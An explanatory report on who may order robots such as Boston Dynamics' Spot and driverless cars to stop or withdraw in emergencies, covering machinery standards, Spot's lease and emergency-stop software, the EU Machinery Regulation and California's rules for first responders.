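# Ordering robots to withdraw in an emergency: who has the authority and how commands are authenticated

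## Stopping a robot and ordering it to withdraw

Robots such as legged machines, drones and driverless cars inspect industrial plants, search damaged buildings and drive on public roads. In an emergency, any of them may have to stop or leave at once. An *emergency stop* is a command or button that ends a machine's hazardous motion and overrides its other functions. A *withdrawal order* is a command to leave an area or go to a safe place. For both, someone has to decide who may give the order, how the robot checks that it is genuine, and what the robot does if the order never arrives.

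Suppose a gas alarm sounds while a four-legged inspection robot is halfway up an enclosed concrete stairway in a gas plant. One worker is at the foot of the stairs, and two on the floor above need the stairs to get out. The robot is a Spot, a 32-kilogram machine made by the American company Boston Dynamics. Its operator can use a tablet to cut power to the motors, halt the robot on its feet, or walk it out. The release 2.0 edition of the company's *Spot User Guide* has enough detail to work out what would happen in each case.

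If the operator uses the emergency stop, Spot loses motor power, collapses and may fall down the stairs onto the worker below. Its computers keep running, so the robot could still be a spark risk in a gas cloud.

If the operator halts Spot, it stands in place and won't hit anyone for now. But it is in the way of the two people upstairs, who cannot pass it on the stairway without coming closer than the 2 metres Boston Dynamics wants between people and a working Spot.

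Walking the robot out is slow. Spot must face up the stairs and must not turn on them, so it has to back down toward the worker at the bottom, who has to get out of the way first. Once the worker has moved, walking it out is probably the best of the three options, provided the operator still has video and a connection.

The *safe state* of a robot is the condition in which it endangers people least, given where it is. On a level floor, Spot is about as safe as it gets when it is sitting with its motors off. It sits down and turns them off by itself after losing contact with its controller, but Boston Dynamics warns that on stairs it may slide or fall while trying to sit.

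### Stop categories and the emergency-stop standard

Engineers classify stops by what happens to the power, using a scheme from IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines. *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, by the equipment manufacturer Schneider Electric, briefly summarizes the scheme. In a category 0 stop, power to the actuators (the motors or cylinders that produce motion) is cut immediately, and the machine comes to rest depending on gravity and its momentum. In a category 1 stop, power stays on while the machine brings itself to a halt and is then cut. In a category 2 stop, the machine halts under control and the power stays on.

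Spot has a rough counterpart for each stop category. Its emergency stop behaves like category 0. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes a safe power-off command for programmers that sits the robot down gently before the motors lose power, which is close to category 1. The ordinary stop button on the controller, which leaves Spot standing, resembles category 2.

| Type of stop | Motor power | Nearest command on Spot | Likely result on a stairway |
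|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Off at once | Emergency stop | Collapses and may fall down the stairs |
| Category 1 | Off after the machine has halted | Safe power-off | May slide or fall while trying to sit |
| Category 2 | Stays on | Ordinary stop | Stands in place with live motors |

A category 2 stop, however, does not qualify as an emergency stop. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, rules it out for shutdown in the event of danger. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), the first edition of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850, had the same restriction. It required an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chose between them by assessing the machine's risks. So the one command that keeps a legged robot upright on a stairway is not an emergency stop in that sense. The rule is reasonable for machines that stay put without power,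 such as lathes and conveyors, because they lose little by losing power, while live motors could move them again through a software fault or a stray command.

The third edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires the emergency stop to work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once someone has triggered the stop, it stays in effect until a person deliberately resets it. The reset must not start the machine, because somebody may have an arm inside it when a colleague releases the button.

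In an emergency, the reset rule makes a decision to cut a robot's power hard to reverse. A Spot that is still standing can take a withdrawal order almost immediately, but after a power cut its motors stay off until someone cancels the stop. The operator must then check that nobody is within 2 metres, power up the motors and perhaps have the robot roll itself upright, which Boston Dynamics advises against on uneven or slippery surfaces and near other objects. If that fails, two people have to lock out the motors and carry the robot by its handles, which during a gas alarm means sending them toward the hazard.

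ISO also requires designers to ensure that nobody has to think about the consequences before pressing the emergency stop. Boston Dynamics asks operators to use the emergency stop unless Spot is on stairs or somewhere else where its collapse would do more harm than failing to stop it. The instruction is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the ISO clause because operators have to weigh the consequences first. ISO does exempt machines whose risk an emergency stop would not reduce. But that exemption is written for machines regardless of location, and an emergency stop would reduce Spot's risk on a level floor but not on a stairway.

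### Where cutting power does harm

Factory machines have the same problem as legged robots. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, counts leaking hydraulic lines among robot hazards partly because the loss of pressure can let an arm drop on a worker. Leuze, another sensor manufacturer, points out that gravity can pull down a vertical axis without a brake even after someone has safely shut off the compressed air. Other machines coast, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* advises keeping everyone out of the area until they stop moving. ISO notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as brakes or the magnetic chucks that grip a workpiece, may have to keep running through an emergency stop.

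Stopping a robot has more varied effects outside the factory. A multirotor drone has no lift without its motors, so it falls on whatever is below. A driverless car stays where it is, and may block a lane that a fire engine needs.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, most of which applies from 20 January 2027, includes a general requirement that no moving part of a machine, and nothing it is holding, may fall or fly off. The regulation exempts travel from its general section on stopping and sets separate rules for mobile machines. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. The regulation does not call for the machine to withdraw in any of these cases.

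### Why withdrawal is harder to guarantee

A machine can be designed to stop when something breaks. The first edition of ISO's emergency stop standard required a pull-rope stop to trigger automatically if the rope snapped or came loose. Spot has a lockout button that mechanically disconnects the motors, so software can't turn them on. A robot can't be made to withdraw in the same way, because withdrawal requires power, sensing, a route and a destination, all at the time when conditions at the site are worst.

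According to Boston Dynamics, Spot's battery lasts about 90 minutes in normal operation, and less with payloads or in the cold. If Spot is nearly out of charge while repeating a recorded route, it stops, sits and switches off its motors wherever it is.

Sensing can fail in more ways. Spot's cameras need enough light, detect obstacles only up to 4 metres away and miss glass. The robot also cannot tell when its legs have caught in a cord, which is a problem at a fire, where hoses lie everywhere. It has trouble on surfaces made slippery by dust or liquid, and its upper temperature limit is 45°C.

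The route out is the weakest point of a withdrawal. Spot can repeat a route that an operator has recorded, but if the surroundings have changed too much since the recording, it reports that it is lost, sits down, powers off its motors and signals for help. Boston Dynamics also tells users not to run recorded routes on stairs or around people other than the operator. In the gas plant, the robot could not have left on its own, and a person would have had to drive it. These are the limits of an early software release, and later ones may well be better, though a blocked corridor would still stop the robot from following its route.

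Someone also has to decide where the robot should go. The assembly point outside is full of people, and which side of a gas leak is clear of gas changes with the wind. If the order is only to leave, the robot has to choose a destination itself, and it may have no information about the emergency beyond the order.

The machinery rules contain something close to withdrawal. ISO allows an emergency stop to trigger other actions, such as reversing a motion, but gives no requirements for them. The European Union goes further by providing for a supervisor who watches an autonomous mobile machine from a distance and may only stop it, start it, or move it to "a safe position and a safe state". The machine may allow these actions only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. This condition is reasonable in ordinary operation,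 but in a fire, smoke over the camera would prevent the supervisor from moving the robot out. Read literally, the condition would also disable the remote stop, which is very unlikely to be the intention.

### Authentication and authorization

Anyone close enough to press the red emergency stop button on a machine can use it. In 1996 ISO called for such buttons to be within easy reach of the operator and anyone else who might need them. Unlike a button press, an order sent by radio or over a network does not show that the sender is present or has a legitimate reason to command the machine.

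The receiver must therefore check two things. *Authentication* means checking who sent a command and that nobody altered it on the way. *Authorization* means checking that the sender is entitled to give that command. A command can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a robot may verify that a message came from a particular contractor's tablet, but the contractor may have no right to send the robot anywhere. The fire officer in charge of the scene may have that right but no way to prove it to a robot her department has never dealt with.

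Spot's software separates authentication from the right to command the robot. Boston Dynamics requires a program that has already authenticated to acquire a lease, which grants that right, before it can operate Spot. The European Union requires both in general terms. A remote-controlled machine must respond only to signals from the intended control units, and the manufacturer must prevent unauthorised use of the controls where necessary. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, as far as the circumstances and risks require.

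Under the European rules, when a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops. Anyone at a control position may therefore stop the machine, even though only one person at a time may drive it. Requiring less authorization to stop a machine than to move it seems right if the machine is harmless when still.

### Obeying a false order and failing to obey a true one

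Any check on an order can lead a robot to obey an unauthorized order or fail to obey a genuine one. With the same tools, a stricter check makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. Better tools can reduce both errors, but someone still has to decide how strict the check should be.

Even without an attacker, guarding against unintended stops can slow down necessary ones. On Spot's touchscreen, the operator selects a red stop button and then "Confirm". The extra tap prevents an accidental collapse but briefly delays the stop in a real emergency. A combination of physical buttons on the controller stops the robot without this confirmation. For ordinary stop buttons, ISO advised in 1996 that measures against accidental operation should not make the button harder to reach.

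A little arithmetic shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the probability that an order is genuine, given everything the receiver has been able to check. Let *F* be the harm from obeying a false order and *M* the harm from failing to obey a true one. Obeying carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*, and refusing carries *pM*. Obeying is the less harmful choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

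On a factory press, a false stop spoils a batch and a missed one crushes a hand. If the crushed hand is 99 times as bad, the press should stop for any order with more than a 1 percent chance of being genuine, which in practice means stopping for anyone. For the robot on the stairway with a worker below, a false stop may injure the worker, so *F* could be as large as *M*, and the threshold rises to 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but a false stop really is more dangerous on the stairway than at the press. The formula also has a fixed *p*, but *p* changes when people want to cause trouble, because a robot known to obey doubtful orders will attract more of them.

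Who gets hurt depends on which order is involved and on whether the robot obeys a false order or ignores a genuine one. A false stop endangers anyone underneath the robot or behind it on the road. It also harms people relying on the robot's work, such as a crew waiting for gas readings. When a robot ignores a genuine stop, it usually hurts someone within its reach.

A robot that obeys a false withdrawal order leaves people who need it, perhaps a trapped worker who has no other camera or radio, and moves among people who don't expect it to. If it ignores a genuine order, it may block an escape route or a rescue crew, or remain as a possible source of ignition. The owner may also lose the robot, but that loss is only financial. The manufacturer and the owner decide how strict the checks are, but refusing a genuine order mostly harms workers, bystanders and firefighters, who had no part in that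 decision.

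## Who may command the robot within the organisation that runs it

Boston Dynamics' *Understanding Spot Programming* takes programmers through the steps required before Spot can move, in this order: log in, satisfy its software stop, obtain the lease, power the motors and synchronise clocks with the robot. Different people can block the robot at different steps, so the sequence shows fairly precisely who has authority over it.

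Access to the robot requires a login. In a 2024 white paper on security, Boston Dynamics describes two roles for account holders. An administrator can configure the robot, while a user can only operate it, for example by driving it or sending it to a location. A successful login gives the user's program a token that works only on that robot. A mission computer mounted on Spot's back can log in with a person's password or, as Boston Dynamics recommends, register under its own identity and wait for an authenticated user to approve it.

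Synchronised clocks let the sender limit how long a command stays valid, so that the robot does not act on an old one. If the clocks drift apart, an authorised operator could lose the ability to command the robot. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Release Notes* list a known fault in release 4.1 in which a controller's clock may drift so far that the robot starts rejecting its messages.

### One holder of the lease

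Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service* allows only one owner at a time to hold the lease, which is the right to command the robot. A program can acquire the lease if nobody has it, and keeps it by sending a short message at regular intervals. Programs that only read data from the robot, such as its camera images, don't need the lease. When a program finishes, it returns the lease, and another can acquire it without waiting.

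If the messages stop for long enough, the lease goes stale and any other program may acquire it. If none does, the original owner gets it back by reconnecting. An operator who loses the connection by carrying the tablet behind a thick wall may therefore still have control after reconnecting, or may find that a mission program has taken it.

Each new lease has a higher number than the last. An owner can delegate control by adding numbers to the end of the lease. A mission program with lease [6] might pass [6, 1] to the navigation software, which passes [6, 1, 1] to the software that moves the legs. The robot compares leases from left to right and follows the one with the higher number at the first difference, so [6, 1] beats [5, 13]. Once the robot issues lease [7], every lease that begins with 6 is out of date, and the delegates lose control along with the owner.

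A program can also take the lease by force. Boston Dynamics says only a human who knows what they are taking control from should do this, but the rule depends on programmers following it. DroneDeploy, a drone and robot software company, documents an "acquire" command that takes the lease from whoever has it. A start-up script from a university laboratory, UW Robot Learning (2021), does the same, and a comment in the script compares this to the "hijack" option in the operator's interface.

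So the lease system doesn't distinguish a site manager from a trainee, and whoever took the lease last has it. Boston Dynamics presents leases as protection against accidental commands, which is a reasonable use, but they can't settle a disagreement between two people with accounts. The organisation has to do that itself, by making rules or limiting who gets an account. The robot's record of lease holders isn't good evidence of who is in charge either, because each program sets the name that appears there.

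### Many holders of the stop

Several people can each have the power to stop Spot without holding the lease. Each program that can stop the robot is an *endpoint* in Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service*, and it can run on the operator's tablet, a mission computer or a laptop in the control room. Boston Dynamics' *Creating an E-Stop endpoint* includes an example program that shows a red STOP button on the screen.

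To set up the software stop, a program sends the robot a configuration listing the expected endpoints and the maximum time each may go between check-ins. Each endpoint then registers for a place on the list and starts checking in. At every check-in it reports one of three levels. One level permits motor power, another makes the robot stop and sit down before losing power, and the third cuts power immediately.

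Let *t*ᵢ be the time since endpoint *i* last checked in correctly, and *T*ᵢ the time it is allowed. Once every endpoint on the list has registered, the robot permits motor power only if, for every *i*,

endpoint *i* reports "permit" and *t*ᵢ < *T*ᵢ.

One refusal therefore overrides any number of permissions, and silence counts as a refusal once a time limit passes. The main endpoint's limit can be as long as 65,530 seconds, or just over 18 hours, which is so long that its silence would hardly work as a veto.

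To show that it is still running, an endpoint must take a number sent by the robot, flip every binary digit (1010 becomes 0101) and send the result back. A wrong reply does not restart the timer. Since anyone can flip digits, a correct reply doesn't prove who sent it. It also doesn't prove that a person could still press the button, because a program's screen can freeze while a background process keeps replying. Boston Dynamics therefore advises programmers to make the check-ins depend on the screen still working.

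The veto is also crude, because an endpoint can only take away motor power. It cannot make Spot stand still, since the ordinary stop is a movement command and requires the lease. On the gas plant stairway, a safety officer with a stop button could make the robot collapse or try to sit, but only the lease holder could halt it on its feet.

Every endpoint adds another way to stop the robot by mistake. If each of *n* endpoints has an independent probability *q* of dropping out during a mission, the robot loses power with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a hypothetical *q* of 2 percent, this probability is 2 percent with one endpoint and about 9.6 percent with five. Endpoints on the same Wi-Fi network tend to fail together, so the real increase is probably smaller.

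### An operator, a mission program and a safety officer

Suppose Spot is inspecting pumps on a level floor. An operator has a tablet, a mission program is running the inspection, and the site safety officer has a laptop with a stop button. Both the tablet and the laptop are stop endpoints. The tablet started the day with lease 5, and the mission program now has lease 6.

Some organisations already separate the two powers in roughly this way. UW Robot Learning (2023) requires at least two people to be present for outdoor work, and the tablet must be ready to stop Spot even when another device is controlling the robot.

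A smoke alarm sounds, and the operator wants to drive the robot, Spot, out through the east door. He pushes the joystick, and the tablet sends a command under lease 5. Spot rejects it because the mission program holds lease 6, which is newer, and walks on to the next pump.

The operator now takes the lease by force and gets number 7. The robot then rejects the mission program's commands, including any from the navigation software working under the program's lease. The operator keeps control unless the mission program is written to seize the lease back whenever it loses it, in which case the two could keep taking the robot from each other. In release 4.1, Boston Dynamics fixed a similar problem in one of its own example programs, which kept trying to power the robot off and so would "fight for control over the robot" with Spot's autonomous mission software.

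Meanwhile, the safety officer has seen people coming in through the east door and wants the robot to stay where it is. She presses stop on her laptop, and Spot halts, sits down and powers off its motors. The operator still has the newest lease but can't move the robot while its motors are off. The officer can't choose where it goes next, because she doesn't have the lease.

Once the people have passed, the officer realises that Spot is sitting in front of the door. Neither she nor the operator can move it alone. She has to set her laptop back to "permit", which allows the motors to start but doesn't start them. The operator then has to use his lease to power the motors and stand the robot up. The mission program can't do either step, because it is not an endpoint and has lost the lease.

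If the officer agrees to the restart but her laptop battery has died, the robot keeps the power off, much as it would if she had refused. Unless she can get the laptop running again, someone has to take the laptop off the list.

### Editing the list of endpoints

There are good reasons to let someone edit the list of endpoints, but anyone who can edit it can also remove every software veto on it. When a program sends a new configuration, the robot deletes all the registered endpoints and cuts motor power at once, so a standing Spot drops to the floor. The program can then register itself as the only endpoint, report "permit" and, if it has the lease, power the motors. A single function in Boston Dynamics' programming library makes the program that calls it the only endpoint.

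If the operator did this during the smoke alarm, he could drive the robot into the doorway over the safety officer's objection. The button on her laptop would no longer work, and she might not find out until she pressed it.

Replacing the stop configuration on a Boston Dynamics robot doesn't seem to require administrator rights. The company's programming guide, written for an early release, lists the same "user" token for the stop service as for the lease service, and its walkthrough replaces the configuration without any further login.

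DroneDeploy's *E-Stop* warns against unexpected changes to the list of those who can stop Spot, because everyone in the stop chain must be able to stop the robot if necessary. DroneDeploy's own software takes an existing place on the list where it can, and customers can forbid it to edit the list. This setting restricts only DroneDeploy's software, and another program with a login could still replace the list, so the company's claim that it eliminates any potential for misconfiguration is too strong.

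LTH, the engineering faculty of Lund University, documents a Spot driver program with a setting that claims control of both the robot's body and its emergency stop as soon as the program connects. This saves time for a researcher working alone, but on a busy site it could leave the person driving the robot with the only software emergency stop.

Spot used to require at least one stop endpoint before it would power its motors, but since release 3.3 it can run without any. Boston Dynamics' *Keepalive Service* now lets programs set *policies* for what the robot does when it loses contact. A policy might start walking the robot back after 15 seconds without contact and shut off its motors after 25. Registering a stop endpoint creates a policy with a matching time limit, but Boston Dynamics says that this policy is safe to remove and that programs may remove policies at any time.

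A site that relies on silence as a veto would probably have to protect these policies as well as the list. Robotics 24/7's *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 update* (2026) reported a newer release in January, so the details may have changed.

Editing the list does not remove the physical stop button, which DroneDeploy says is at the rear of the robot's body. Boston Dynamics says that any active stop, hardware or software, prevents the motors from powering on. But the safety officer would have to get within arm's reach of a moving robot to press the button, possibly in smoke.

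A driver who can edit the list alone can overrule anyone who has only a software stop. It is therefore sensible to give the right to edit it to someone else, who contacts the owner of a missing endpoint before removing it. A site could also require two people to approve the change.

### Why the right to restart should be the narrowest

An organisation can grant three rights over a robot: to stop it, to order it to withdraw, and to restart it after a stop. Many people can hold the right to stop, because a mistaken stop on a level floor mainly causes delay and a person needs only one good reason to press the button.

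Withdrawal is more demanding, because the person ordering it needs to know which way is clear and where the robot can wait. Spot's lease system has no separate permission for withdrawal, so anyone who can drive the robot out of a building can also drive it anywhere else. The safety officer has to either persuade the operator to move it or take over the driving.

One of two partial substitutes is Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*, which lets a driver decide in advance that Spot should walk back along its recent path if it stops receiving commands. The decision applies only to that driver, so a colleague who takes over has to enable the function again. The software stop also overrides the return, so if an endpoint exceeds its time limit on the way, Spot sits down and powers off. The lost connection that started the withdrawal may therefore also end it, and an extra endpoint makes this more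 likely.

The other substitute is an example program from Boston Dynamics that uses Orbit, the company's software for managing robots, to send the robot back to its dock, which would have to be somewhere safe. Orbit accounts have different sets of permissions, so an organisation that wanted to let guards send the robot back without letting them drive it would probably start with those permissions.

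The right to restart the robot should go to the fewest people. Before restarting it, a person has to know that no reason for stopping it remains, including any reason that only someone else knew about. For example, the safety officer may have stopped Spot because a worker was kneeling behind a pump, out of view of the operator's cameras.

People also behave differently around a robot that has stopped. They step over it, reach underneath it or pick it up by the handles. A mistaken restart then runs its motors close to people who no longer expect it to move. Ordering a walking robot to withdraw can hurt people too, but they can see that it is already moving.

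The main objection to a narrow right to restart is that a stopped robot can't withdraw until someone restarts it. If the only person allowed to do so has already left the building, a robot blocking a doorway will stay there. The right should therefore belong to a few people, at least one of them on duty for every mission, rather than to one named manager who may be at home. Restarting Spot requires agreement from every stop endpoint and a command from the lease holder. That is reasonable with two endpoints, but with ten it could take a long time to move the robot.

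### The remote supervisor in European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), lets one person hold all the remote supervisor's powers to stop a machine, start it and move it to a safe position. These powers cover *autonomous mobile machinery*, meaning machines that can travel and work safely without constant interaction with an operator. The regulation also allows manufacturers to restrict some functions to certain categories of operator, so the right to restart a machine could be separate from the other two.

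The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but machines that manufacturers placed on the market before then under the previous directive may stay on sale. It does not cover ordinary motor vehicles, means of transport by air, or machines specially designed for the military or police, so driverless cars and many drones are excluded. It has no similar exemption for fire services.

The supervisor does not have to watch the machine all the time. But the machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation, movement and safe positioning, and must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active.

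That last requirement resembles Spot's older rule that at least one stop endpoint had to be present. A newer Spot running a mission with no endpoints would need another supervisory function to meet the requirement.

A supervisor's order does not override the robot's safety functions, which the control system must keep performing by itself while it carries out a remote order. For example, a robot ordered to leave the building must still avoid people in the corridor.

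Under the regulation, only a deliberate action on a control may restart a machine after a stoppage, whatever the cause. This rule is separate from the general section on stopping, so the exemption for travel does not affect it. The one exception is that a machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone intervening, if this does not lead to a hazardous situation. That exception would be hard to rely on in an emergency, when the surroundings may have changed since the robot stopped.

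The person starting a machine must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people and give them time to get away or prevent the start. These conditions support allowing only a few people to restart the robot, because few people at an emergency will be able to check that the conditions are met.

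Some of the regulation's requirements also apply to editing the list of endpoints, though it never mentions such lists. Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device must not lead to a hazardous situation. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software or configuration, legitimate or illegitimate. A separate clause forbids operators from changing settings if the change could create a hazard.

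If the manufacturer relied on the safety officer's veto to make the robot safe, these rules would very likely cover the list that contains it. The manufacturer would then have to prevent the operator from removing her from the list during the smoke alarm. A record of the change would help investigators but would not stop the robot.

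## When police and firefighters may order robots away

A robot's owner can decide who gets an account and who may hold the lease. A fire captain who finds a driverless taxi parked across her hoses has no account or lease, and the company that runs the car may have nobody nearby. Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code, which took effect on 1 July 2026, gives officials like her legal powers over driverless vehicles. The legislature passed it in 2024 as part of Assembly Bill 1777.

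The law followed a run of incidents in San Francisco. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) reports that by August 2023 the city's fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference from driverless cars that year. Cars had blocked fire stations or crews on their way to an emergency, driven into emergency operations, or hit or nearly hit firefighters or their equipment. Cruise and Waymo, which ran the cars, did not disclose their own counts.

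Marketplace's *How do we keep robotaxis from disrupting emergencies* (2025) reported that dispatchers in San Francisco and Phoenix e-mailed the type and location of an emergency to robotaxi companies, which were supposed to keep their cars away. Armand Shahbazian of Seattle's transport department called what happened next "a little bit of a black box", because cities didn't know whether the companies could use the information.

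### Four ways to reach a driverless car

Section 38751, as published by FindLaw, places its duties on the manufacturer that holds the vehicle's permit and gives officials four channels.

| Channel | Who may use it | What the manufacturer must provide | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency telephone line | Emergency response officials | A remote operator who can stop the vehicle or get it moved | 30 seconds to answer |
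| Voice device on the vehicle | Emergency response officials nearby | The same | 30 seconds to connect |
| Override system, if the vehicle has one | Law enforcement and firefighters | Access and training | None |
| Emergency geofencing message | Emergency response officials | A direction to its fleet to leave or avoid an area | Two minutes |

Only the override system lets an official control the car directly. With the other three, the official tells a company what she wants, and the company commands the car. The company therefore has to verify that the caller is genuine, and the car has to authenticate the company's command.

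The section applies only to vehicles that operate without a human operator on board. Goods vehicles of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more do not need a voice device or override access, but their manufacturers must still answer the telephone and act on geofencing messages.

### Who counts as an official

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, adopted its *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* rules in 2026. The rules kept an open-ended definition of *emergency response official*, which "includes, but is not limited to" emergency dispatchers, peace officers and first responders. They define first responders as law enforcement, fire department and emergency medical personnel.

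A paramedic therefore qualifies, but it is unclear whether a gas company's repair crew does. In a December letter to the DMV, San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA (2025), counted civilian traffic-control officers as emergency response officials, although neither the statute nor the DMV's rules mention them.

A good reason to leave the list open is that, at a wildfire, the person who knows which road is about to burn may be a forester or a power-line engineer. But an open list makes authorization difficult. The person answering the telephone may be sure that a caller is a supervisor at the gas company and still not know whether the law allows the supervisor to give the order.

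Section 38751 also doesn't rank officials. A police officer may want a car left where it is because it is evidence, while a fire captain wants it moved. In such a conflict, Spot's software would give control to whoever took the lease last. Under the section, the remote operator would have to choose which official to obey or wait for them to agree.

### What the remote operator has to be able to do

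The emergency line must be free for public agencies and open whenever one of the manufacturer's driverless vehicles is on a public road. The remote operator who answers must have "situational awareness" of the vehicles and be able to immobilize a vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as an official directs.

Section 38751 requires the operator to be able to act, but does not by itself oblige the operator to do what the official wants. Other traffic laws may well oblige a robotaxi company to obey a police officer. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* goes further for driverless trucks, requiring a truck's remote staff to follow directions from first responders when conditions on the truck's route require a detour.

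Some discretion for the operator is useful because the robot's camera may show an injured person behind a car whom a dispatcher across town can't see. Discretion also gives the operator time to ask who is calling.

The statute joins the three abilities with "or", so a manufacturer could argue that one of them is enough. This matters for robotaxis without a steering wheel, which a firefighter could not drive away. The DMV's first draft would have required remote staff to let officials move the vehicle. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the DMV returned to the statute's wording after makers of purpose-built robotaxis doubted they could comply. If a manufacturer could choose immobilization alone, officials could order a car to stop but not to withdraw, which would not address their complaints about cars immobilized outside fire stations.

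The DMV's version of the telephone duty could also allow a longer delay than the statute does. Under the statute, the operator who answers must be able to stop or move the car. The DMV asks manufacturers to certify that support staff with situational awareness answer within 30 seconds and, in a separate item, that they have support staff who can stop or move the car. Its definition of support staff includes customer service. A company could truthfully certify both items even if the person who answered had to find a colleague to stop or move the car, and the 30 seconds would not include that wait. The company would still have to comply with the statute, but the DMV could not tell from the form whether it did.

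### Knowing that the car will stay stopped

An official who has asked for a car to stop needs to know that it won't start again. In its December letter, SFMTA described a crash near a freeway on-ramp where firefighters found as many as five or six driverless cars stopped near an overturned vehicle with injured people inside. The crew couldn't tell from outside whether the cars would stay stopped, so they built barriers to protect themselves and their patients.

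An early draft of the DMV's rules would have required an external indicator showing when a vehicle would remain stopped. The DMV dropped the requirement, reasoning that vehicle equipment is a matter for NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator. SFMTA replied that no law required the deletion. A 2025 California law allows turquoise lamps that show when the automated system is engaged, but these lamps would not show whether a stopped car was about to move.

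In the meantime, companies use their own signals. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2025), the hazard lights flash at about twice the normal rate when autonomous mode is disabled. Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025) describes indicator panels that are green in autonomous mode and otherwise orange, purple or unlit. A firefighter at a crash involving both brands has to remember both sets of signals or phone the companies.

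### Moving the car by hand

If a vehicle has an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, the manufacturer must give law enforcement and firefighters access to it and training in its use. They may use it to immobilize the vehicle completely or to move it as the emergency requires. This requirement does not cover dispatchers or paramedics. A paramedic alone at a crash may ask a remote operator to move the car but has no right under the section to take the controls.

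During the DMV's consultation, some commenters worried that publishing override instructions for first responders would teach other people to misuse the system. The concern is reasonable, because the instructions have to reach thousands of officials, so they would not stay secret for long. Controlling access each time the override is used would be safer than relying on secrecy, and Tesla's plan does this with an identity check.

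SFMTA, San Francisco's transportation agency, objected to the override for a different reason. It said public employees should not have to "serve as valets" for disabled cars. The city's crews had waited as long as 90 minutes for company staff to reach cars in trouble, sometimes with several vehicles in the way. When nobody came, officers and firefighters could themselves move cars that had human controls, with help from remote staff.

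### Two minutes to direct the fleet

An *emergency geofencing message* directs driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. The official who sends it can identify the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary method, and must say how long the restriction should last. Within two minutes of receiving it, the manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area".

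The statute and the adopted rule make clear that the two-minute limit applies to directing the vehicles to leave, not to clearing the area. Live in the Future, a website, incorrectly told its readers that cars must clear the zone within 120 seconds of receiving the order. California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), summarizes the rule as a duty to "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes", which could be read either way.

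The difference can be large. Let *r* be the time it takes to get the message to the manufacturer, *d* the time the manufacturer takes to issue its direction, *c* the time the direction takes to reach the car, and *v* the time the car needs to drive out. The area is free of that car after

*r* + *d* + *c* + *v*,

and the law limits only *d*. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers 4,400 feet in two minutes. Tesla's usual geofence covers everything within 1,000 feet of a point, so it is 2,000 feet across. A car could drive into the area and out the other side before its manufacturer had to send anything. In gridlock, *v* has no upper limit at all.

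The DMV's announcement says that cars already inside the restricted area must exit and that others may not enter, but it sets no deadline for the exit. If a car breaks this restriction, its manufacturer may lose part or all of its permit, depending on the circumstances. A fixed deadline would be hard to justify, since a car surrounded by fire engines may have no safe way out. Without one, though, an incident commander who needs the street empty at a particular moment will still have to send someone to check that it is clear.

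### How long the area stays closed

The official must base the initial duration on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. The restriction ends when that time runs out unless an official extends it. The section sets no maximum duration or area and includes no procedure for cancelling a message early.

The DMV's April 2025 draft would have kept the area closed until the agency that had requested the closure cleared it. SFMTA (2025) objected in a June letter that this would burden dispatchers and first responders, and asked the DMV to use the statute's wording instead. The DMV agreed to follow the statute.

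Shahbazian told Marketplace that cities like Seattle have as many as 800 dispatches a day. If a dispatcher sent a one-hour geofencing message for each of them, about 33 areas would be closed at any given time. Under the DMV's first draft, somebody would also have had to reopen 800 areas a day. Few dispatches would need a closure, but even 80 closures a day would be a nuisance.

Expiry also limits the damage from a false message. Under the first draft, if an impostor closed an area, it would have stayed closed until an agency that had never requested the closure cleared it. Under the adopted rule, the area reopens automatically when the closure expires, although the impostor sets the expiry time.

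### No rule for checking the sender

The section lets an official deliver a geofencing message by "commonly available communication methods", which would seem to include telephone calls and e-mail. A small-town fire department can therefore use the system without buying equipment, but anyone else can also call or e-mail, and the section includes no method for the manufacturer to authenticate the sender.

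The statute's definition of an emergency geofencing message doesn't specify the sender. Another clause says that an official may issue one, but the two-minute duty begins when the manufacturer receives "an emergency geofencing message". Read literally, that could include a message from a passer-by about a real fire. The DMV closed this gap in its deployment rules, which apply the duty only to a message "from an emergency response official". A manufacturer may therefore ignore a message from an impostor, provided it can tell that the sender is not an official.

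Under a general security provision, manufacturers must certify that their vehicles meet applicable industry standards for defending against cyber-attacks, unauthorised intrusions and "false vehicle control commands". This wording covers a hacker who sends a forged instruction to a car, but not a caller who lies to a support centre, because the company then sends the car a genuine command. The DMV's definition of cyber security does include protecting communications and remote assistance systems, but only from threats to "electrical or electronic components", and a lying caller deceives a person.

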